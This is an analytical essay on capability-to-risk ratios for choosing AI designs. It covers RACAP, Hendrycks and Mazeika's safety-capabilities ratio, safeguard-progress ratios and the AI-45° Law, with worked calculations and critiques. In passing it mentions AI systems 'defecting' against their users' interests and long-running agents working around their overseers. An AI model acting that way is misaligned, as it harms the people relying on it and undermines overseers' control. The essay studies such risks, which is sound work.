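# Capability-to-risk ratios for choosing AI designs: what they measure and where they mislead

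## What a capability-to-risk ratio is and who has proposed one

A capability-to-risk ratio is a score for comparing AI systems. It divides a measure of what a system can do by an estimate of the harm the system is likely to cause. A designer who relies on the ratio picks the system with the highest score.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, to process its suppliers' invoices. It is choosing between two designs, and the figures here are invented. The general agent runs on a large language model with access to email and the payment system. It handles 90 of 100 test invoices correctly, and the company expects it to cause about $600 of damage a month through problems such as wrong payments and leaked data. The narrow agent runs on a small model constrained by fixed rules. It handles 60 of the invoices correctly, and the company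 expects it to cause about $200 of damage a month.

Somebody has to weigh 30 extra invoices against $400 of extra damage. The ratio does this with two divisions: 90/600 gives the general agent 0.15 correct invoices per dollar of expected damage, and 60/200 gives the narrow agent 0.30, so the narrow agent wins. It is easy to see the appeal. One score can sort fifty designs as easily as two, and nobody has to say what a correctly processed invoice is worth. (That last convenience is a little suspicious, since the company presumably cares a good deal what an invoice is worth.)

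Capability is how well a system can accomplish tasks, whether or not it has permission to. If the general agent could wire money abroad, that counts towards its capability even if company policy forbids it. Risk means the harms a system may cause, weighted by how likely they are. Expected loss expresses risk as one number, the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its cost. A 1-in-1,000 monthly chance of a data leak that would cost $50,000 adds $50 a month. The total doesn't distinguish frequent small errors from one unlikely disaster, since either could produce a figure of $600 a month.

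Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, describe risk more loosely, as the product of a hazard, exposure to it and vulnerability to it. On a car journey, for example, driving more slowly reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seat belt reduces vulnerability. They say the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so the formula works as a checklist of places to intervene and doesn't produce a dollar figure.

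Some choices don't need a ratio. If a third invoice agent handled 55 invoices and caused $250 of damage a month, the narrow agent would beat it on both counts. Removing every design that loses in this way leaves the Pareto frontier, the set of designs for which no alternative is at least as good on every measure and better on one. The general and narrow agents are both on it. A ratio also ranks the third agent (0.22) below the narrow agent (0.30), but it is useful mainly for choosing among designs on the frontier, where more capability comes with more risk. A decision-maker can instead set a risk budget, the most risk they will accept, before comparing designs. A budget of $500 a month rules out the general agent however many invoices it handles.

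At least four published proposals sound like the ratio in the invoice example. Only RACAP actually is one.

| Proposal | Numerator and denominator | What it ranks | Advice to a designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACAP | Capability score over expected harm | Individual systems | Choose the design with the most capability per dollar of expected harm |
| Safety-capabilities ratio (2022) | Safety metric over general capability | Research methods | Prefer methods that raise safety and leave general capability alone |
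| Safeguard progress to capability progress (2023) | Progress on safeguards over progress on dangerous capabilities | The whole field, with a companion ratio for research projects | Little directly; it tells funders to back work that mainly reduces large-scale risk |
| AI-45° Law (2024) | Improvement in safety over improvement in capability, with a target of 1 | Paths of development, for a model or for the field | Raise both together, and add safeguards when capability runs ahead |

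### RACAP: capability per unit of expected harm

The most explicit formula comes from the researcher Ozzie Gooen, whose exploratory website, the Delegation Risk Framework, treats risk as a resource to measure and budget, much like computing power or money. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Glossary* defines Risk-Adjusted Capability, or RACAP, as

RACAP = capability score / delegation risk

Delegation risk is an expected loss in dollars per period. It is the sum of probability times damage over all harm modes, the specific ways that using a system could cause damage. The capability score combines estimates of how many kinds of goal a system could achieve and how coherently it pursues them. The same glossary lists a similar ratio from finance, risk-adjusted return on capital, which divides profit by risk capital and lets a bank compare its units.

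RACAP ranks systems, so it applies directly to the invoice agents, and the advice is "Higher RACAP = better system design." The reasoning is that a designer who only minimised risk would use no AI and get no benefit. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority* therefore defines the goal as the most capability within a risk budget, "or equivalently" the highest risk-adjusted capability. These two goals are not equivalent in general. With a budget of $700 a month, the first leads to the general agent and the second to the narrow one.

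### The safety-capabilities ratio

Hendrycks and Mazeika had a different user in mind, a researcher who has invented a technique for making models safer and wants to know whether it has made anyone safer. They start from the mixed effects of general capability, such as accuracy on typical tasks and skill at reasoning. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage, whether somebody misdirects it or it acts destructively by itself. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that evaluators may judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help with weapon design.

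Hendrycks and Mazeika describe two ways a researcher could improve model A's score on a safety metric. Model B improves only on that metric. Model C also becomes more capable in general, a side effect they call a capabilities externality. Suppose model A scores 50 for safety and 50 for capability, model B scores 60 and 50, and model C scores 70 and 70. Model C would rank first on a safety leaderboard, but its ratio of safety to capability is 1.0, the same as model A's, while model B's is 1.2. Model C's extra capability may also create dangers that the safety metric does not cover, so a better safety score can fail to lower total risk.

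Work on capabilities often improves safety, and work on safety often improves capabilities. Pretraining a model on large amounts of data makes it both more accurate and more robust. Training a model on human preferences, which looks like safety work, tends to make it smarter because users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness consists of accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. Work on accuracy is ordinary capability research, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

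They recommend measuring how a method affects the safety metric, then how it affects a standard sign of general capability, such as accuracy at classifying images. They say a method should improve the balance between the two, and more cautious researchers should look for methods that leave general capability roughly unchanged. Their test case is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs or behaviour unlike anything in training. Across ordinary image models, anomaly detection improves along with accuracy, but some techniques improve it with little change in accuracy.

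Hendrycks and Mazeika use the word "ratio" loosely, as they signal with "so to speak". If it were calculated literally, making a model less capable could raise its score. For example, a model with 50 for safety and 25 for capability would score 2.0 and beat model B. They clearly do not want researchers to damage their models in this way. Their advice concerns the direction in which a method moves a model, and it gives no way to choose between finished products.

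It also treats capability in the opposite way from RACAP. If safety is read as the inverse of risk, RACAP amounts to capability *times* safety, while the 2022 ratio is safety *divided by* capability. An upgrade that let the general agent handle 95 invoices with the same expected loss would raise RACAP and lower the 2022 ratio. The two differ because Hendrycks and Mazeika assume that plenty of other people will advance capabilities, so safety researchers add most by doing the work those people leave undone. They tell colleagues who say that safety research needs more capable models to study to let the rest of the field build them. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone choosing an invoice agent, who needs the agent itself to be capable.

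Later work has tested the 2022 paper's central hypothesis. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, gathered results for 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They reduced these results to one capabilities score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation, and then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capabilities score. On their scale, 100% means an identical order and −100% a reversed one.

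The correlation with capabilities was 82% for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral knowledge, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Both are above the 67.5% average among the capability benchmarks themselves, so by this measure the two "safety" tests are capability tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. Others had negative correlations, such as −87.5% for a test of hazardous biological knowledge, scored so that less knowledge counts as safer.

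Two measures of calibration gave very different results. The Brier score, a common measure, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while root-mean-square calibration error correlated at 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a ratio that used it as the safety measure would include capability in both the numerator and the denominator. Ren and colleagues therefore ask the makers of every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. They add that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

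Choosing a safety benchmark is just as difficult, because different benchmarks can rank the same models differently. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran agent-safety benchmarks on models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but worst on recognising harmless agent behaviour as harmless. AgentHarm gives no separate credit for refusing, so a weak agent may look safe because it fails at the task. Small samples can also mislead. Across seven models, the two scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Anyone who wants a single safety score for a ratio therefore has to decide which behaviour it should measure.

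### Progress on safeguards and progress on capabilities

A ratio can also describe a whole field. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) wrote *Safeguarding the safeguards* for governments, international bodies and foundations that might fund alignment work. They argue that society should aim for a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on potentially dangerous capabilities. Safeguards include alignment (technical work to make AI systems act as their developers intend), regulation, and steps such as better defences against cyberattacks.

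Alignment work could raise the wrong side of this ratio. Most concretely, training on human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, and more useful products earn more money, which can pay for the next, more capable model. Useful systems also speed up AI research directly. Findings from alignment research can carry over into capability research, researchers can relabel capability projects to win safety grants, and talk of how dangerous AI might become can persuade people that it is worth building. Guest and colleagues do not estimate the size of these effects, and they suspect that some are small because so many people are working on capabilities anyway.

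A funder cannot steer a whole field, so the paper proposes a second ratio for individual projects. It measures how much a project reduces large-scale risk relative to how much more useful it makes AI systems. Companies have strong reasons to pay for usefulness, so public money goes further on work they neglect, such as detecting deception in models. The rule applies to spending at the margin, and a funder with a large budget will fund the best projects first and then move on to those with lower ratios. Estimating the ratio is hard even for specialists, and some of the paper's reviewers disagreed with its examples.

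A project can have a good project ratio and still leave society worse off, as the paper's "dangerous valley" problem shows. Suppose that a developer would earn $10 million from deploying a system but would bear only a tenth of any harm (the figures are invented). If the expected harm is $200 million, the developer's share is $20 million, so it doesn't deploy the system. Alignment work then cuts the expected harm to $50 million and the developer's share to $5 million. Deployment becomes profitable, and society ends up $40 million worse off than it would have been without the alignment work. Although the system became safer, the outcome got worse because the developer decided to deploy it, and neither of the two ratios includes that decision. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing as one remedy, with regulators able to block a deployment that carries more risk than society will accept.

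Since 2023, developers have adopted thresholds of this kind more than ratios. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily published safety frameworks that describe how they will evaluate and control their most advanced models. The frameworks define tiers of risk, mostly for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and the definitions vary by company. A threshold marks the point at which a model needs stronger protection, but does not specify how much usefulness would make up for a given danger.

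### The AI-45° Law

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed the AI-45° Law at a conference in July 2024, and Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) set it out that December in *Towards AI-45° Law*. The law is a rule for developers to follow, under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate, with some flexibility. On a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, development would follow a 45-degree line. Yang and colleagues believe that actual development has strayed far below this line and produced "crippled AI", powerful but fragile systems with safety patched on afterwards.

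Expressed as a ratio, the law is improvement in safety divided by improvement in capability, with a target of 1. The target distinguishes it from the other proposals, in which a higher ratio is always better. In *R²AI*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that a system that stays below the line risks catastrophe, but also that rising above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation". On this view, a team whose model is well above the line has room to add capability.

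But an angle depends on the units of both axes, and the law doesn't define how much safety equals one point of capability. If a laboratory regraded its safety tests so that every score doubled, a path that climbed at 27 degrees would now climb at 45, with no change in any model. Equal rates of improvement also don't close an existing gap. If a model scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety, gaining 10 points on each still leaves a gap of 30. Sun and colleagues present a chart on which leading models score much higher on capability than on safety, and they interpret this as evidence that safety is lagging. They may be right, but part of any such gap could reflect harder safety tests.

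The laboratory has applied the law to a single model. In *SafeWork-R1*, Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) further trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B with reinforcement learning, using automated checkers for safety, values and knowledge. Scores rose by an average of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general ones. Safety improved about three and a half times as much as capability, which is far from a 45-degree path but makes sense if the model started below the line and was catching up. By the standards of 2022, the result is a version of model C. The balance improved, by roughly 29% if the two averages are comparable, but general capability also rose, which the AI-45° Law counts as a success and the stricter advice tells researchers to avoid.

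Shanghai AI Laboratory has relied on zones to make decisions about deployment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) reports tests of 18 models against "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which mark intolerable outcomes. Models in the green zone can go into routine use with monitoring, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and those in the red zone require suspending development or deployment until the risk comes down. None of the 18 crossed a red line, and most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Each area of risk has its own lines, so a good result on cyberattacks cannot offset a bad one on persuasion, as it could in a single ratio.

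An update by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers newer models and remedies. One training method reduced the shift in models' opinions under manipulation by up to 62.36% without lowering their general capabilities. This is about the closest published result to model B. Instructions and safety reminders in an agent's prompt gave only superficial protection against unsafe habits the agent picked up over time.

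Zhou has also taken the argument into policy. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports that Zhou wrote an article in the Chinese internet regulator's magazine criticising companies for building models first and adding guardrails later. Since March 2026, Zhou has also chaired a working group at TC260, China's cybersecurity standards body. TIME's *Zhou Bowen* (2026) describes the post as a central role in deciding how to measure the risks of frontier AI.

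## Calculating the ratio step by step

Of the four proposals, only RACAP comes with worked calculations. Ozzie Gooen's website applies it to eight systems, from a pocket calculator to an imaginary autonomous agent, and gives reasons for most of the scores, though nobody measured any of them. Gooen wrote the site in a few days with a lot of help from Anthropic's language model Claude, and warns in the Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site* that the formulas and numbers are "illustrative, not validated". It is therefore more useful to examine the reasoning that connects the dollar figures than to criticize any one figure, because a designer with better data would still rely on that reasoning.

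To calculate the ratio, an evaluator lists the harm modes, multiplies the probability of each by its damage, and adds up the results. The evaluator then scores the system's power and agency, multiplies those two scores, and divides the product by the harm total.

### Adding up the harms

The simplest calculation on the Delegation Risk Framework's site, in *A Walk-Through*, involves no AI. Alice gives Bob $1,000 in cash to carry across town. Bob might lose it (2% × $1,000 = $20), steal it (1% × $1,000 = $10), arrive late and spoil a deal (5% × $200 = $10) or hand over only part of it (0.5% × $500 = $2.50). Alice's expected loss is $42.50 per delivery. A locked bag that only the recipient can open would cut the chance of theft to 0.1% and rule out partial delivery, reducing her expected loss to $31. The bag is therefore worth up to $11.50 per delivery to Alice.

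An AI system gets the same treatment, one component at a time. The Delegation Risk Framework has an example of a research assistant with three parts:

- A summariser could misrepresent a paper ($100 a month) or leak data ($50).
- A code deployer could release buggy code ($1,000) or malicious code ($100).
- A coordinator could send a task to the wrong place ($20) or grant excessive permissions ($500).

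The total is $1,770 a month. Gooen then adds a verifier that catches 99% of malicious code, which cuts that item from $100 to $1. The new total should be $1,671, but Gooen gives $671, which leaves out the $1,000 for buggy code. With the capability score unchanged, RACAP rises by 6% using the correct total and by 164% using the published one.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Delegation Risk Calculator* does the multiplication, but users must enter every failure, its probability and the damage it would cause. A harm that nobody thinks of counts as zero. Gooen acknowledges in the framework's *Introduction* that the result is "only as good as your estimates".

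### Scoring power and agency

The numerator starts with two scores, which the Delegation Risk Framework defines as

power score = average, over many possible goals, of how well the system could achieve each one

agency score = the best fit between the system's behaviour and any simple goal

Gooen scores power from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of humanly achievable goals that the system could also achieve. GPT-4 gets 35, since it can write, reason and program but can't do anything physical. AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, gets 3 because it can do only one thing.

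To score agency, an evaluator tries out simple goals and looks for the one that best predicts what the system does. "Win the game" explains about 99% of AlphaGo's moves, and Gooen gives it 0.75 out of 1. No simple goal explains more than about 75% of GPT-4's behaviour, and it gets 0.35. ("Produce plausible next tokens", meaning the next fragments of text, explains about 90%, but Gooen considers that goal too complex to count.)

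The scores so far roughly follow the definition, but those for the calculator and the spam filter don't. "Give the correct answer" explains 100% of what a calculator does, and "classify email accurately" explains 98% of what a spam filter does, so by the definition these are the most agentic systems on the list, along with AlphaGo. Gooen gives them 0.05 and 0.15, reasoning that a calculator doesn't optimise anything and a spam filter does so only during training. Most people would agree that a calculator is not an agent, but the formula doesn't include the judgement that rules it out, so two evaluators could apply the same formula and get very different scores.

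A more rigorous measure exists, but it doesn't solve this problem. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes the system pursues a given goal with some level of skill, and the other assumes it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The goal-based prediction beats the random one by 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, or by the maximum of 0.69 if the mouse always finds the cheese. A calculator that never makes a mistake would also get the maximum, if its output counts as a choice. The maximum rises with the number of choices, so anyone comparing a Go program with a chatbot would have to rescale the results first. MacDermott and colleagues have tried the measure only in small experiments.

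Another difficulty is that incompetence can look like a lack of agency. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, find its way through simple mazes. The model made fewer optimal moves as the mazes got larger and more cluttered, although its instructions stayed the same. An agency score based on how often "reach the exit" predicts the next move would therefore fall in harder mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that evaluators also need to look at a model's internal representations. RACAP could count competence twice, because greater competence may raise both a system's power score and its agency score, and the next step multiplies the two.

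That product is effective capability:

effective capability = power score × agency score

Gooen multiplies power by agency on the grounds that getting things done takes both the ability to affect the world and the coherent pursuit of an objective. But Gooen's agency score measures how well a simple goal predicts a system's behaviour, and a predictable system need not be effective. Multiplying would make more sense if agency meant the fraction of its ability that a system actually uses, because the product would then be a reasonable estimate of what the system gets done. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measure something similar in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its capabilities towards the goal it has been given. They infer those capabilities from subtasks, then look at whether the model uses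 them on the full task, and they found that most models fall short.

### Five systems

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Worked Examples* gives these results, with risk in dollars per month.

| System | Power | Agency | Effective capability | Delegation risk | RACAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | $5 | 0.020 |
| Spam filter | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | $50 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4 | 35 | 0.35 | 12.25 | $500 | 0.025 |
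| AlphaGo | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | $1 | 2.250 |
| Hypothetical autonomous agent | 65 | 0.90 | 58.5 | $50,000 | 0.001 |

AlphaGo's ratio is about 90 times GPT-4's. This ranking would hold despite large errors in the risk estimate, since AlphaGo's expected harm would have to be about $92 a month, rather than $1, for the two ratios to be equal. But AlphaGo is no help to anyone who needs a system for something other than Go. Power is an average over all goals, and the ratio divides that average by risk, so a system can rank first and still be useless for the task at hand.

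The calculator nearly ties with GPT-4, although GPT-4's effective capability is more than 120 times higher. Their order depends on the agency judgement discussed above. The calculator would rank ahead if its agency score were 0.07 instead of 0.05. If Gooen's own fit percentages replaced the agency scores, the calculator would get 0.40 and GPT-4 would get 0.05.

Gooen draws a different conclusion from the table, that designers may want systems with high power and low agency. This is odd, because AlphaGo has the highest RACAP of the five systems with low power and the second-highest agency score. If risk stays the same, more agency always raises RACAP. If AlphaGo had a calculator's agency but kept its own power and risk, it would score 0.15 instead of 2.25.

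### Three research assistants

In a second, more realistic example, Gooen compares three designs for a research assistant. In the monolithic design, one agent plans, searches, writes and makes the decisions. In the decomposed pipeline, ordinary code passes the request through a narrow searcher, a narrow summariser and a narrow writer. In the human-review design, an AI makes suggestions and a person approves them.

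| Design | Power | Agency | Effective capability | Delegation risk | RACAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic agent | 50 | 0.70 | 35 | $10,000 | 0.0035 |
| Decomposed pipeline | 40 | 0.20 | 8 | $500 | 0.016 |
| Human review | 30 | 0.15 | 4.5 | $100 | 0.045 |

Gooen emphasises that the pipeline's ratio is about 4.5 times the monolithic agent's. The ratio for human review is nearly 13 times the monolithic agent's. Ranking the designs by this ratio reverses their order by effective capability.

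Most of the gap in effective capability comes from agency. Going from the monolithic agent to human review cuts power by 40% but effective capability by 87%. The 87% cut seems too large, because the reviewer makes decisions that the monolithic agent would have made itself, and the reviewer and the AI together may accomplish far more than a score of 4.5 suggests. On the other hand, the ratio leaves out the reviewer's wages, and a few hours of a specialist's time could easily cost more than the $100 of expected harm.

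### Capability cancels out

Every delegation risk in these tables is a figure that Gooen entered by hand. The Delegation Risk Framework also contains a second definition of the same quantity:

delegation risk = effective capability × misalignment

Misalignment here means how far a system diverges from the interests of the person who delegates to it. Putting this definition into the ratio gives

RACAP = (power × agency) / (power × agency × misalignment) = 1 / misalignment

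Power and agency cancel out. If this definition of risk is right, ranking designs by RACAP is the same as ranking them by misalignment, so there is no need to estimate capability.

The cancellation weakens Gooen's argument for low agency, which is that "agency multiplies both capability AND risk". If agency multiplies both by the same factor, it has no effect on the ratio. Halving GPT-4's agency score, for example, would cut its effective capability to 6.125 and its risk to $250, leaving RACAP at 0.0245. Power cancels in the same way. Suppose a self-improving agent starts with a power score of 10 and $1,000 of monthly risk. At the fastest growth rate in Gooen's examples, its power would reach 74 within a year and its risk about $7,400 a month, with no change in RACAP. Gooen advises designers to monitor this growth rate separately, which is sensible because the ratio would not reflect it.

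There is one way around the exact cancellation. Gooen also proposes a composite capability score, α × power + β × agency + γ × power × agency, where α, β and γ are weights that nobody has chosen yet. The worked examples use only the product. With the full composite, the algebra gives

RACAP = (γ + α/agency + β/power) / misalignment

Lower agency now raises the ratio if α is positive. But if β is positive, lower power raises it too, so the formula would rank weak tools above strong ones.

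To find where the pipeline's advantage comes from, we can divide each system's risk by its effective capability. This gives the misalignment implied by Gooen's figures, in dollars per month per point of capability.

| System | Agency | Implied risk per point of effective capability |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 0.75 | $0.44 |
| Research assistant with human review | 0.15 | $22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | $41 |
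| Calculator | 0.05 | $50 |
| Research assistant as pipeline | 0.20 | $63 |
| Research assistant as monolithic agent | 0.70 | $286 |
| Spam filter | 0.15 | $333 |
| Hypothetical autonomous agent | 0.90 | $855 |

At the monolithic agent's rate of $286 a point, a pipeline with 8 points of capability would carry about $2,290 of risk. Gooen entered $500. So about $7,710 of the $9,500 difference in risk between the two designs reflects lower capability, which does not change the ratio. The other $1,790 or so accounts for the whole 4.5-fold improvement, and it comes from a judgement that pipelines carry less risk per point of capability. That judgement may well be correct, but the calculation assumes it and so provides no evidence for it.

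The figures also show no steady link between agency and risk per point. The spam filter and the human-review assistant have the same agency score, but their rates differ by a factor of 15. If these rates measured misalignment, a calculator would be less faithful to its user's interests than GPT-4, and a spam filter less faithful than an autonomous research agent. The more natural reading is that the rates don't measure misalignment, and that the hand-entered sums and the formula for misalignment describe different things.

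To justify a preference for low agency, Gooen would need to show that risk grows faster than capability as agency rises. For instance, if risk were proportional to power times agency squared, RACAP would be proportional to 1/agency, and less agentic designs would score higher. There is reason to expect something like this, since a system that holds on to a goal for weeks has more opportunity to work around its overseers, but this is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

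Gooen's own account of where harm comes from also conflicts with calculating risk as capability times misalignment. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Decomposition* separates accidents, such as bugs and invented citations, from defection, in which a system effectively pursues something other than its user's interests. Accidents generally become rarer as systems become more capable, while defection may become more dangerous. Under the formula, a summariser that got better at reading papers would do more damage by misreading them. In the research assistant example, accidents account for $1,276 of the $1,770 total risk and defection for $494, so the formula is plausible for at most 28% of the total.

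Capability matters again when the two kinds of harm are treated separately. Suppose, using invented rates, that each doubling of capability halves the accident risk and doubles the defection risk. Expected loss falls to $1,626 after one doubling, then rises to $2,295 after two and about $4,110 after three. RACAP rises at every step and ends at 3.4 times its starting value, even though expected loss has more than doubled.

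Even a perfect measure of misalignment would not be enough to decide whether to trust an agent with a task. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that delegating in a particular context can be the best choice despite significant misalignment, because the agent may be more accurate than the person or have options the person lacks. 1/misalignment leaves out these differences in capability.

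### Can a system be powerful without being an agent?

Preferring high power and low agency can still be good advice, whatever the formula implies. The advice rests on a conjecture Gooen calls the strong tools hypothesis, which holds that developers can build AI systems that accomplish a wide variety of difficult tasks without coherently pursuing goals of their own. If so, people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI without first working out how to give it the right goals. The Delegation Risk Framework's *The Strong Tools Hypothesis* collects arguments on both sides, and Gooen leaves the question open.

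The best argument in favour is that such tools already exist. Gooen gives search engines an agency score of about 0.1 and compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, about 0.05. The user decides what to look for, and the kind of search engine Gooen has in mind handles each query separately and can only return results. Designers could build the same limits into more advanced systems.

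These tools are less clearly powerful in the relevant sense. Compilers are very useful, but they do one job, and power is supposed to measure breadth. Gooen lists calculators here as having "medium" power, after giving them 2 out of 100 in the worked examples. Search engines are a better case, since they help with almost any goal, although the user does most of the work. Effective capability is also a poor way to recognise a strong tool. With an agency score of 0.1, even a system with the maximum power score of 100 would have an effective capability of only 10, less than GPT-4's.

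The main argument against the hypothesis is that hard tasks need planning. To use tools well, a system has to choose among them, combine them over many steps and check whether the result is good, which is much of what people mean by agency. Developers can also add agency to a model that has little of it through scaffolding, software that gives the model memory, tools and a goal, and feeds the results of each action back to it. Gooen scores a code-completion tool at about 0.25 and an autonomous coding agent at about 0.6, though both might run on similar models. The coding agent keeps the same objective while it writes code, runs tests and fixes errors.

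The same weakness affects "Scientist AI", a more ambitious design proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would estimate how likely different answers to a question are and would have no goals of its own. The paper acknowledges that somebody could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next to achieve a goal and telling it what happened. Keeping Scientist AI non-agentic would therefore depend on security and law as well as its training. A designer who gives a model a low agency score has to consider whether the score will still apply once customers connect the model to their own software.

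The hypothesis looks harder to defend for long practical tasks given what AI systems can do in 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent achievements that include moving a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and autonomously finding, validating and drafting patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Such work requires an objective that persists through a long series of actions, as with Gooen's coding agent. In principle a person could guide a tool with no memory through the same job, one request at a time, but it would be much slower. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need humans to become economic bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them. The research assistant with human review, which won Gooen's comparison,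 has this kind of bottleneck.

Mathematics is a more encouraging case. The same list includes a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Here the user chooses the problem, the output is text, and nobody has to trust the system to trust the proof. It isn't clear that such a system has low agency, however. Searching for a difficult proof can take long and coherent effort, and the goal "prove this theorem" might predict the system's behaviour about as well as "win the game" predicts AlphaGo's. Both systems can still be fairly safe because they have few ways to affect anything outside the problem. Gooen also attributes AlphaGo's $1 risk mainly to its confinement to the game. Restricting what a system can affect may help designers more than trying to make it less goal-directed.

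Long-running agents may also be less coherent than their successes suggest. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models repeatedly on the same science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, and divided the models' errors into bias and variance. Bias is the consistent part, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models spent longer reasoning or acting. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but often less consistent ones on hard questions.

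This doesn't make such agents strong tools. Hägele and colleagues measured the make-up of errors, not how often they occur, so an agent that completes 95 tasks out of 100 and fails erratically on the other five would still get a high agency score. But if most of the harm came from erratic failures, making the agent less goal-directed might barely reduce it, and the designer would do better to test the agent and check its work.

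## Estimating capability

Gooen's power scores are guesses, and a designer choosing between real systems would prefer measurements. To measure capability, evaluators choose a set of tasks, try to get the model's best performance on them, and combine the results into a score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, calls this whole process an "evaluation", including the test conditions and grading method. Changing any part of it can change the score even if the model stays the same.

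The company with the invoices can test both agents on a sample of last month's invoices. Public benchmarks consist of tasks that somebody else chose, often because a computer can grade them easily. A high benchmark score is evidence of how well an agent will handle invoices only if models that do well on the benchmark also tend to do well on invoices.

### Getting the best out of a model

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because it refused, was poorly prompted, lacked a tool or ran out of time. Elicitation means removing the obstacles other than lack of ability, so that the score reflects what the model can do. Refusals count as obstacles because capability includes what a system can do without permission. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a commentary on the release of that Anthropic model, warns that evaluators with shallow access may miss dangerous abilities that users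 later find with more time and better techniques. It contrasts shallow access with the access given by DeepMind, which let outside testers turn off safety filters.

The test setup can also determine which model scores higher. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. If the two models carried the same risk, a capability-to-risk ratio based on the standard scores would favour Fable, but replacing Astra's standard score with its adapted one would make the ratio favour Astra.

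There is a case for each comparison. The standard setup treats the models alike, while the adapted one may be closer to what a skilled customer would get from Astra, though a setup adapted for Claude might raise Fable's score too. A designer should probably test each system in the form in which it will run and estimate its risk in that same form. Dividing Astra's 100% by a risk estimate for the standard setup would inflate its ratio by 42%, and any tools or memory that improved the score could also create new ways to cause harm.

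Scores also depend on how much computing power the model may use while it works. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that OpenAI presented the results of its reasoning models o1 and o3 as curves, with computing power on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on such a chart means that each gain of the same size multiplies the computing power required by the same factor. A single score is one point on a curve, so a designer needs to know whether the model was tested with about as much computing power as the system will have in use.

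### Combining the results

The simplest index is an average of benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 at its highest setting in November 2026. Averages are easy to understand, but they work only if every model has scores on the same benchmarks, and benchmarks stop separating the best models once those models all score near 100%.

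The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. As the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe, the method places models and benchmarks on one scale and can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks. In a standard version of the theory,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

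If the slope were 0.1, for example, a model with an ability of 140 would succeed on 73% of a benchmark of difficulty 130 and 27% of one of difficulty 150. A statistician estimates abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit known results. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models' results link their benchmarks.

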